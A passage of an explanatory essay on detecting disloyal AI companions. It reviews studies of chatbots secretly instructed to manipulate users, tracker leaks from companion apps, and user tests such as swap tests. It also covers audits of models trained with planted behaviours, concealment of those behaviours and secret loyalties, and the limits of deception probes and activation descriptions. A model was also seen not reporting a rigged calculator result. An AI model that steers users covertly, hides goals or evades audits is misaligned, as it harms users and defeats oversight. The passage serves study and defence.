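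The experiment also gives a rough likelihood ratio for the feeling of being steered. The neutral chatbot is the closest available baseline, since no version was free of promotion. Its scores imply that about 10% of its users reported bias. Such reports were about twice as common with the persuasive chatbot and one and a half times as common with the subtle one. By this estimate, a user's sense that something is off is weak evidence of steering. Not having that sense is almost no evidence against it, because more than three-quarters of the people talking to either persuader felt nothing amiss.

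The chatbots' methods suggest that omissions and one-sided advice are better warning signs than dramatic remarks. The persuasive chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to a sale were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Its descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. A shopper would have no reason to object to one dull description, since the pattern is visible only to someone who compares many.

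The subtle chatbot used fewer of these tactics and influenced about half as many people. A companion trying to avoid notice might also have to steer its user more gently, but it would have months to do it.

When participants were offered a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. That share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups after participants learned which books were sponsored. So satisfaction with a choice is poor evidence that nobody steered it.

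People would probably check more when choosing a mortgage than a cheap novel, because they have more at stake. The study also barred participants from looking the books up elsewhere, which would have been the easiest way to protect themselves. But the chatbots had to promote randomly chosen books, whereas a real advertiser would match its products to people's tastes.

### Advice about money and friends

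An earlier experiment is closer to Ines's situation because one of its scenarios was a conflict with a close friend. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either three purchasing decisions or three emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns.

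All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. One tried to help, and another had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. The researchers counted how often participants switched to a harmful option, including switches from one harmful option to another.

For emotional problems, this happened in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the one that had only a secret aim and 41.5% with the one that also had tactics. For the financial results, the paper's abstract reports 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a secret aim, but its results section reports 28.3% and 61.4%. The lower figures are the ones to use because they match the detailed table in the supplement, where the percentages for each assistant add up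 to 100% across the possible outcomes. They would not do so with the abstract's numbers. The lower figures put the effect of manipulation at 33 percentage points instead of 26.5. The assistant with the list of tactics had 59.6% in both places, so a hidden aim was enough to cause the harm without any special training in psychology.

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% called the assistant with a secret aim helpful, compared with 78.9% for the one with manipulative tactics and 97.5% for the honest one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 86%, 76% and 87%, respectively.

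Only 23 of the 154 participants with a manipulative assistant mentioned an ulterior motive, as did one of the 79 with the honest assistant (counts calculated from the percentages and group sizes). Such mentions were most common, at 28.9%, among people who discussed money with the manipulative assistant that had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten people with either manipulative assistant mentioned an ulterior motive, and the difference from the honest assistant could easily be due to chance.

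Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not ask about ulterior motives and only searched general comments for any mention of one. Some participants may have had doubts without writing them down. Someone can also find an assistant helpful and still think it is trying to sell something. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to think that people are better at noticing manipulation when the subject is a friend than when it is a fitness tracker. Participants resisted manipulation more often in the emotional scenarios but commented on it less.

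### Noticing and resisting

A person can also notice a problem and still do as the chatbot suggests, or resist without noticing. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics. Participants could flag any turn they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and followed the chatbot's suggestion in 77% of those cases. They flagged false claims to human feelings or experience more often, at 14%, but complied almost as often.

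Some participants had a monitoring program that warned them as soon as it detected a manipulative turn. The warnings cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, although these people flagged no more turns than the others and reported no greater awareness. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that users can be protected before they become good at detecting manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants, likewise measures separately how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures manipulation by the shift in a person's beliefs, which works whether or not the person notices the manipulation.

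People are better at spotting the signs when they know the subject. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for three tasks, and then the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give bad advice. That version recommended passwords of three or four characters, two antivirus programs at once and no automatic screen lock.

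Participants distrusted the bad advice in 17 of the 28 cases with a clear rating and the good advice in 8 of 42, so they distrusted bad advice about three times as often. Most distrusted the bad advice about screen locks, which contradicted what they already knew, but only two of six doubted the bad advice about antivirus programs. Eight people still followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it.

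Nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had swapped the chatbot. One participant, told to disable the screen lock, supposed that it was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. This guess was sensible because mistakes are far more common than sabotage. Lit and colleagues also found that the benign chatbot had invented reasons for leaving a screen unlocked for half an hour, and people distrusted that advice too. They were judging how odd the advice was without considering why the chatbot gave it. Ines has even less information to judge by, because she cannot look up whether Paul is a good friend.

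### Feeling understood

Many people trust a companion because it seems to understand them. That feeling may be a good reason to enjoy the conversation, but it is little evidence of loyalty. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a companion needs to understand its user both to give her good advice and to steer her toward a hidden goal.

The experiments offer limited support for this. Sabour's assistants all received a description of the participant's personality. Participants who discussed purchases rated how personal the advice felt at 7.7 out of 10 for the honest assistant, 7.5 for the one with a secret aim and 7.0 for the one with tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the ratings were 7.1, 7.4 and 6.6. None of these differences was statistically significant. In the bookshop, the persuasive chatbot tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often than it did other books, and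 readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more.

Treating the feeling as a warning would be just as wrong. A companion is no more likely to be disloyal because it remembers the anniversary of her father's death. Its knowledge of her does increase the harm it could do if it were disloyal, which is a reason to care about what she tells it, but that knowledge isn't a sign of disloyalty.

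### What false suspicion costs

If everyone who saw the sign in the example with 100,000 companions stopped using their companion, about 83 people would give up a harmless one for each person who escaped a disloyal one. Many would lose little, but someone with few other people to talk to could become lonelier. A user who decides that everything the companion says is a trick may also ignore its advice to see a doctor. Users can start to suspect other people too. If Ines concludes that somebody planted the advice about Paul, she will want to know who, and she may accuse the wrong person.

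The danger is greater for people prone to paranoid beliefs, meaning unfounded convictions that others intend them harm. They may see a companion's kindness as a cover, its clean record as patience, and its denials as lies, and treat being unable to rule out betrayal as proof of it. A clean record does leave the probability that a companion is waiting to betray its user roughly where it started, but for most companions that probability is low.

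Asking a sycophantic companion may make this worse. If a user asks every night whether the companion is spying on him, it may eventually say yes and give convincing details, even though it is only agreeing with his fear.

There is little evidence here on how such users respond to manipulation or to warnings about it. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to avoid distressing them, but this left out some of the people most likely to be harmed.

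Suspicion has probably become a problem in itself when it spreads from the AI companion to the phone, the neighbours and the doctor, or when the person can't name anything that would reduce it. More questioning of the companion is then unlikely to help. Someone the person trusts could look at the records instead, and a doctor can help with the fear whatever the records show. The complaint is still worth checking, because people with paranoid beliefs can also have dishonest companions, and their beliefs don't make evidence such as an empty sent folder any weaker.

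People can learn about manipulation without becoming suspicious of everything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which showing people the techniques of misinformation in advance helped them tell good information from bad without making them more distrustful in general. That research was not about companions. They also cite evidence that people stop paying attention to warnings that appear too often, so if a companion app flagged every compliment, users would soon ignore the flags.

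A 1.2% probability justifies a small precaution, such as checking the sent folder or keeping bank letters out of the companion's reach for a week, but not ending a friendship with Paul or cancelling the companion subscription.

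## What can users test for themselves?

Ines can compare her companion's claims with records it doesn't control, change one detail of a question to see whether the answer changes, and check where the app sends her messages. She cannot read the companion's system prompt or inspect its model. These checks are much better at sorting out the ordinary explanations for bad advice than at finding out whether the model has a goal of its own.

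### Comparing its claims with the records

If the companion runs errands, the easiest check is to list what it said it did last month, pick ten items at random and look them up in the bank's app, the sent folder and the calendar. Ines should do this herself, not through the companion, and also look for entries she never asked for. In the newsletter theft, her sent folder would have contained a bank letter sent to a stranger, and a victim of the Gemini calendar attack might have noticed an event they had not created.

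An outgoing message to an unknown address suggests that an outsider is involved, and Ines should cut off the companion's access to her mail before investigating further. One missing message is probably just a mistake, and even several missing messages to Paul could be the result of the companion storing the wrong address for him.

Ten correct claims are only mildly reassuring. If one claim in 20 were false, a random ten would include a false one about 40% of the time, and Ines would have to check about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A bank statement is better evidence than the sent folder, because a companion that can delete mail could remove a sent message but cannot edit the statement.

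### Asking the same question elsewhere

Ines can test whether the advice about Paul comes from something in her own account by opening a second account under a new email address, connecting nothing to it and pasting in the same complaint. Both accounts should have the same subscription, because a free account may run on a cheaper model than a paid one. She should ask several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model can answer the same words differently. If the companion usually defends Paul in the new account and condemns him in hers, the likely cause is a wrong note in memory, an injected instruction that the companion saved there, or her own months of complaints. If it condemns him in both, the cause is more likely the model or the system prompt.

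In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, opening a fresh account would not have helped participants, because the researchers had altered the security chatbot's model itself. Its password advice conflicted with any published guide, but participants had no internet access during the session to check one.

Ines could also ask an unrelated system about Paul, but it is hard to know which systems are unrelated. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 25 Android apps for mental health, coaching and companionship, including Replika, Talkie and Pi. According to fourteen of the privacy policies, outside AI companies process users' data, but only five named the companies, and four of those named OpenAI. Two apps with different characters may therefore run on the same model.

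Even unrelated models share habits such as flattery, so if a second system also blames Paul, that is weak evidence that the first was right. Ines can test for flattery by retelling the story to her companion as if she were Paul. If the companion now blames Ines, it is probably siding with whoever is speaking.

### The swap test

Suppose Ines suspects that her companion favours a bank called Alder over its rival, Birch. She can't tell from a single recommendation, because Alder may have had the better offer. The swap test removes this problem by presenting the same offers again with the bank names exchanged.

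1. She writes 20 pairs of savings offers. In one pair, for example, an account pays 4.1% interest with a monthly fee, and another pays 3.6% with no fee.
2. She asks the companion to score both offers out of 100, with Alder's name on the first and Birch's on the second.
3. In a new conversation, she exchanges the names, leaves everything else as it was, including the order, and asks again.
4. She adds up the two scores for each bank. The bank with the higher total is the one the companion favoured in that pair. If the totals are equal, she writes a new pair.

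Suppose the first offer scores 70 as Alder's and 62 as Birch's, and the second scores 66 as Alder's and 60 as Birch's. Alder's total is 136 and Birch's is 122. Both totals cover the same two offers, so the difference can't come from the offers. It comes from either the names or random variation in the scores.

In the 20 pairs, the companion favours Alder 16 times. If the names made no difference, each pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses can turn out in 1,048,576 ways, and 6,196 of these, or about 0.6%, contain 16 or more heads.

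So chance is a poor explanation, as long as Ines named Alder as the suspect before she started. If 16 results for Birch would have impressed her just as much, the figure doubles to 1.2%. If she had tested ten different pairs of banks and remembered only the most striking result, chance alone would have produced a result this lopsided about 11% of the time.

The result shows that the companion favours Alder. The 0.6% is not the chance that the companion has no hidden goal, which also depends on how common hidden goals are. The strength of the preference is uncertain too, because with 16 out of 20, the companion's long-run rate of favouring Alder could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%.

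The result also doesn't show who caused the lean, or why. The provider may earn a commission from Alder, or someone may have planted the preference. But the model's training text may contain more praise of Alder, or Birch may have a bad record that the invented offers leave out. Ines may once have told the companion that she likes Alder. Running the same 20 pairs elsewhere narrows down the possible causes.

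| Where the lean appears | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Only in Ines's account | Notes in memory, or an injected instruction that the companion saved |
| In a fresh account too, but not in unrelated systems | The system prompt, the provider's choices in training, a planted loyalty or an accidental habit |
| In unrelated systems as well | Shared training text, or the bank's real reputation |

A bias that appears only in this provider's product is the most suspicious result, but it can still be an accident. Ines would need documents or access to the model to investigate further.

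A result close to even would not rule out bias. A companion that favoured Alder in 80% of pairs over the long run would reach 16 out of 20 in about 63% of tests. One that favoured Alder in 60% of pairs would reach 16 in only 5% of tests, though a bias that small could still be worth a good deal to a bank with millions of potential customers. Ines would need about 150 pairs for a good chance of detecting it.

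The same method works for advice about friends. To see whether that advice depends on what earns the provider money, Ines can describe the same cancelled dinner twice, saying in one version that the friend who cancelled fills her evenings and in the other that the friend uses the same app. She should compare the wording of the answers as well as their verdicts, since the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop experiment relied heavily on flat descriptions and added caveats.

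### Marked information

Ines can test whether her information leaks by making it recognisable. She gives the companion's provider an email alias, a forwarding address that she uses nowhere else and that nobody could guess. If an unrelated company writes to that alias, the address has leaked through a sale, a sharing arrangement or a break-in. This is evidence about the provider or an outsider, not evidence that the model has a hidden goal.

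If an email alias receives nothing, that is weak evidence that the provider didn't share the address. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 42 AI chatbots in May 2026, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Pi, using accounts created for the study. It looked for data sent to trackers, the advertising and analytics companies whose scripts run on other companies' web pages. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that sent trackers the title or text of a conversation, 11 also sent a tracker the user's email address.

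Trackers use email addresses to match people across websites, so they don't need to send any email. Some receive only a hash, a scrambled code that works just as well for matching because the same address always produces the same code. An alias that Ines uses nowhere else gives trackers less to match, although cookies can still link her visits.

A user can also test whether personal details she tells her companion reach advertisers. One matching advert proves little because people see so many, so she needs a comparison. She picks two unlikely interests, such as beekeeping and fencing, and tosses a coin to decide which one to tell the companion about. She doesn't mention or search for either anywhere else, and a month later she compares how many adverts she has seen for each. If she does this with six pairs and sees more adverts for the disclosed interest every time, chance alone would produce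 that result only 1.6% of the time. That would suggest that information from her chats is reaching advertisers, but wouldn't show how.

### Watching what the app sends

If a companion runs in a web browser, a user can sometimes see a leak directly by using the browser's developer tools to record every request the page makes. The user starts the recording, types an unusual phrase, waits for a reply, and switches to another conversation and back. The user then searches the recorded requests for the phrase and the conversation's title. A request that sends either one to a company other than the provider is a leak.

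Bekos and colleagues did a more thorough version of this. Half of the 42 chatbots they tested sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Character.AI sent Meta the conversation's title, which was the character's name, and sent Google the user's email address. PolyBuzz sent Google both the title and the email address. A character's name can be revealing if the character is a therapist or a lover. Pi was not among the chatbots that leaked titles or prompts.

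iAsk, whose companion mode offers emotional support, had the worst result for companionship. It sent the title, the user's exact words and the email address to Google. The researchers' test message for health chatbots mentioned anxiety and an interest in medication.

These leaks look more careless than deliberate. Chat software often uses a summary of the user's first message as the page title, and tracking scripts routinely read page titles. On a shopping site, a title might reveal only an interest in shoes. The provider chose to install the scripts but may not have considered what they would read on a page where users share private things. The true number of leaks may be higher, because the researchers searched only for exact copies of the text, including copies in the standard encoding for web addresses.

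Phone apps and toys are harder to inspect. The Markup's *We Tested Kids' Smart Toys for Privacy. Here's How You Can Too* (2024) gives instructions for a home computer, including how to set up a proxy, a program that sits between the device and the internet and reads the traffic. Many apps do not accept connections through a proxy. Georgiou and colleagues could fully run 20 of their 25 apps. Even with specialist tools, they could not read the traffic from 12 of those 20 and could see only which servers the apps contacted.

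The Talkie app contained 21 trackers, Replika six and Pi five, and the companies' privacy policies named none of them. In use, Talkie contacted eight advertising services, and Replika contacted Facebook. Even without reading Ines's chats, an advertising company could infer from her regular use of a companion app that she may be lonely.

The researchers also typed a marked phrase, PURPLE-CANARY-1234, into the chats. In the five apps where they could both use the chat and read the traffic, including Talkie, the phrase went to the app's own servers, as it must for the companion to reply. A company could then pass on every conversation from those servers, and the phone's traffic would not show it. The traffic did show that Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of its coaching messages straight from the phone to an Amazon speech service. Rocky's privacy policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech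 synthesis.

Encryption keeps strangers from reading a message in transit, but the recipient can still read it, so encrypted traffic doesn't prove that an app keeps messages private. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found that the apps it examined encrypted their traffic but also connected to many outside services.

An unexpected recipient or permission is also weak evidence of bad intent. Some trackers only report crashes. Georgiou and colleagues found that the app Limbic declared permission to use the microphone but didn't mention this in its privacy policy. The company replied that the permission had come with a customer-support component and that the app never used it. The researchers warn against treating their results as direct evidence of deliberate misconduct.

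Monitoring an AI toy's traffic has exposed a serious lapse. In February 2026, staff of two US senators recorded the communications of a Miko 3, a talking robot for children. According to the letter Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published, they found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies, from thousands of conversations going back to December 2025. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) adds that they used publicly available tools. The database did not contain the children's own voices, but a listener could follow the conversations from the toy's replies. The database went offline after the company learned of the problem. The lapse gave outsiders access to the replies, but it is not evidence of how the toy treated the children it talked to.

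### Saying goodbye, cancelling and deleting

Ines could repeat the farewell test of De Freitas and colleagues on a small scale by saying goodbye to her companion on ten evenings, each time after a few minutes of ordinary talk. She should write down each reply before deciding whether it was manipulative.

The user can then threaten to leave for good. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told the companions on five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Linky and Replika asked why. Nomi begged the user to stay and spoke of their friendship. HiWaifu's character sounded slightly hurt and walked away, while Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank face. The researchers sent only one such message per app, so a second attempt might have produced different replies.

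A sad reply may be part of the role, since a companion that seemed indifferent to the end of a long friendship would be odd. To check, Ines can say once that she is leaving the app, and another time that she is leaving this character for a different one on the same app, which costs the provider nothing. If the companion pleads equally in both cases, it is probably playing a part. If it pleads only when she is about to stop paying, the provider's interest is a better explanation. Someone deeply attached to a companion should probably skip this test, because the replies can hurt.

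Two AI toys also discouraged testers from leaving at times, according to a report by the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, quoted in FlowingData (2025). One was a Miko robot, which sometimes expressed disappointment and shook, according to the senators' letter.

The menus are better evidence of the provider's intentions than the companion's replies, since people at the company designed the menus. Ines can count the steps needed to subscribe and to cancel. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu lacked clear information on how to unsubscribe. They also stopped using each app for 4 and then 25 hours and recorded any notifications, a test that is easy to repeat. Linky sent dozens a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens.

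Deletion is harder to test. Of the 25 apps that Georgiou and colleagues examined, eight offered deletion inside the app, 15 accepted requests only by email, and one mentioned no way to delete data. After requesting deletion, Ines can sign up again with the same address and ask about a detail that she told only the old companion. If the new companion gives the detail, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the provider may still have a copy that the companion no longer uses. If the company has already trained a model on her messages, the company cannot reliably remove them from the model.

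### Asking for the data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Ines a right to see the personal data a company holds about her. California has a similar law. She should ask for her conversations, the notes in the companion's memory, any profile the company has drawn from them and the names of everyone who received her data.

*How to Drill Into Silos* (2024), a guide to collecting such data for research, recommends requesting it under Article 15 of the GDPR, because this may return substantially more data than a request under Article 20, which covers moving data to another service. A company may take up to 30 days to answer, and some keep the file online for only a few days.

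The notes in memory are likely to be the most useful part. If they mix up Paul with the colleague who shares his name, the advice was probably a mistake. If they contain an instruction that Ines never gave, an outsider may have put it there. If the list of recipients includes advertisers, that supports the explanation that the provider profits from what she says. She is unlikely to receive the system prompt or an account of how the company trained the model.

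Companies often respond poorly to requests for personal data. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, reviewed what major online services returned in 2023 and found that none met every requirement. The Californian law requires developers to disclose the categories of outside recipients when asked. Georgiou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 109 apps in which only 36% of the developers who answered requests did so.

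Getting an answer to a data request can take persistence. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers helped workers request their data from their employers. One company sent a new procedure with a broken link, which led the worker back to the original form. The researchers sent up to three follow-up requests when companies withheld data, and doubted that workers without legal support would have succeeded. Users of companion apps may not even learn how to request their data, since Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi omitted information about users' rights that the GDPR requires.

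A late or incomplete answer is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding a disloyal companion. Marked information helps here too. If Ines told the companion about beekeeping on 3 March and the file doesn't mention it, she knows something is missing and can ask for it specifically.

### What can mislead the tester

Any companion would say yes to "Are you loyal to me?", but even an honest yes would be weak evidence, because the model has no access to what the company does with its records and may be unable to detect how training changed it. Users can learn more by asking questions whose answers they can check elsewhere, such as whether the app shares data with advertisers. A false answer would still more likely be a guess than a lie.

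Random variation makes single comparisons unreliable, even for professionals. Bekos and colleagues found that most chatbots leaked more to trackers when the user had registered with a Gmail address, but they ran only one session for each kind of account, so they left open whether the address explained the difference.

A companion's memory of earlier questions can skew its later answers. After Ines has asked about Alder 20 times, the companion may record that she is interested in Alder and favour it to please her. She can avoid this by turning memory off or using a fresh account for each conversation. She can then repeat the test on her normal account, with memory on, to see whether the results change.

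Silent updates are a problem for any test that takes weeks. Bekos and colleagues had to drop ChatGPT and Grok from a follow-up experiment because both had removed the trackers in the meantime. If Ines asks all the questions with Alder's name first in March and all the swapped ones in April, she may be comparing two models. She should ask both versions of each question on the same day, so that an update is unlikely to fall between them.

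Software can also recognise a test. The mental-health app Wysa shuts down when it detects certain inspection tools, which is an ordinary defence against tampering. A model might notice subtler cues, such as a new account with no history that asks 40 similar questions about banks. Ines can make her test less obvious by mixing her questions with ordinary conversation or by using decisions she really has to make. But this makes it harder to keep everything else the same, and she could never be sure that the companion had not noticed.

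### Goals that these checks would miss

A swap test can find only a preference that somebody thought to test for. Twenty questions about banks would not reveal a planted loyalty to a politician. Ines can try some obvious triggers, such as mentioning an invented inheritance or a mortgage. But she cannot guess a trigger that depends on a particular name or a future date, and a companion that can read her bank balance may detect that there is no inheritance.

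The test also assumes that the companion favours the same party across similar questions. A companion with a broad loyalty, if anyone managed to build one, might recommend Alder to one user and Birch to another, depending on which was better for whoever it served. It might also steer Ines so gradually that every reply looked reasonable. A fresh account could not serve as a comparison, because it would lack the eight months of conversation in which the steering happened.

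A companion could also treat Ines well while using what she says against someone else, such as Paul or her employer. Its advice to her would not reveal this, and neither would her phone's traffic if the provider's servers passed the information on.

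## What can specialists find by examining the model?

Specialists can ask the model behind Ines's companion thousands of questions, in forms that no app allows. If the provider lets them, or has published the model, they can also read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers call a systematic search for hidden or unintended behaviour an audit. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and a white-box audit also uses its internal workings.

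How well audits work on real products is hard to measure because nobody knows which products have something to find. So researchers plant a known behaviour in a model, train the model not to disclose it, and test whether an investigator who hasn't been told what the behaviour is can identify it.

### A benchmark of planted behaviours

Early tests of this kind used only a handful of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of these behaviours would matter in a companion, such as flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, or steering conversations towards emotional attachment. Others appeared only in particular settings. One model slightly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

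The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training against confession. Half the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The milder training against confession used example answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

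The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the model under investigation, and in most versions of the test it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the average success rates.

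| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internals to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

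The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role of answering users. Training a model not to confess changes what it writes in that role, but apparently has less effect when it continues a document. For example, ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praised Anthropic's staff. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

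These three tools did better than chat only with a helper, a second model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, the investigator never did.

For someone in Ines's position, the most encouraging result is that chat alone reliably exposed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. These behaviours show up in ordinary replies, so it doesn't matter much that the model denies them. They are also the behaviours a provider has most commercial reason to want. Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. One model gave sceptical answers about regulating AI only when someone raised specific legislation, and chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs.

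All these success rates look better than they are, because the investigator had ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right, so it could include nine wrong ones. Someone who always guessed flattery, agreement with mistaken users, self-promotion and emotional bonding, without looking at the models, would be right about four of the 14 behaviours (29%) using only four of the ten guesses. The investigator did not quite do this, since with chat alone it identified agreement with mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. But a real auditor has to tell a provider or regulator which fault the model has, and would need to narrow down a list of ten guesses to do so.

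All 56 models in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. On the other hand, a stronger investigator with more time would probably have found more, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better use of the tools to raise the scores.

A planted loyalty, meaning a secret preference for a person or organisation that was trained into the model, can be even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that black-box audits detected nothing when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and little when they did, and that checks of the training data did better.

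### Probes and dictionaries

At each step, a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Activations can encode information that never appears in the reply, and specialists use white-box methods to try to read it.

A probe is the simplest of these methods. Researchers have the model produce the same statements under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deceive, and record its activations each time. They then fit a formula that distinguishes the two sets. In a linear probe, the formula multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the activation resembles those recorded during deception.

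Probes trained this way work badly on companions, because much of what companions say is fiction. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), these probes often flag stories and role-play as deceptive, so they may be detecting the difference between factual and creative writing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on characters whose claims contradict the facts, and also reports failures on role-play. If a companion plays a ship's captain with the user's consent, an auditor relying on such a probe could receive hundreds of alarms about the captain's lines and overlook one false statement about a subscription.

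Some of the probes' good scores may also come from tests that didn't involve lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to lie and found that many did not hold the belief they were supposed to be denying, which makes them closer to mistaken than dishonest. On models that did hold the belief, detectors based on activations did much worse, while a second model that read the written reasoning still did well.

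*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words, and that earlier work mostly used simple probes trained on a narrow class of deception. It acknowledges that direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors have given mixed results. A reasonable reading is that a probe can flag the kind of deception it was trained on with little computation, but that finding nothing is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

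Sparse autoencoders don't require the auditor to choose a concept in advance. A single activation mixes many concepts, and the autoencoder, a separate network, rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary learned during the autoencoder's own training. Researchers then label each entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

In AuditBench, this method helped with the model that was sceptical about AI regulation. After seeing entries about AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of one. With another model, which faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the dictionary pointed to the right area, programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The labels can also be wrong. *Natural Language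 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well on one set of texts may fail on another.

### Models that describe activations

A newer approach is to train a language model to describe activations in English. One version, the activation oracle, is trained on examples with known answers and then answers an auditor's questions about an activation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name invented details and vagueness as the main problems. They changed the training in four ways but report that the oracles became only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an auditor needs to know how far to trust each answer, and that a confidence figure written by the oracle doesn't help with this.

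Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need examples with known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The measure of success is

1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation),

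so 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who could read the autoencoders' descriptions identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without them, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other white-box tools. None of these auditors could see the training data that had caused the problem. The descriptions helped, but auditors still usually failed, and Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment.

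A good score for rebuilding activations also doesn't show that the descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 40 conversations. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one to four claims falsified, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than chance. For a companion, changing a single claim could turn "is explaining what the subscription costs" into "wants her to keep the subscription".

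Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims in the descriptions, and the rate did not fall with more training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text the model had read, because claims about the model's aims can't be checked by looking them up.

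One of their examples shows how such a description might mislead an auditor. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. A separate method showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on that answer. The researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The model should still have mentioned the conflict, but that is a much smaller fault than deception.

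### Why white-box tools failed on the harder models

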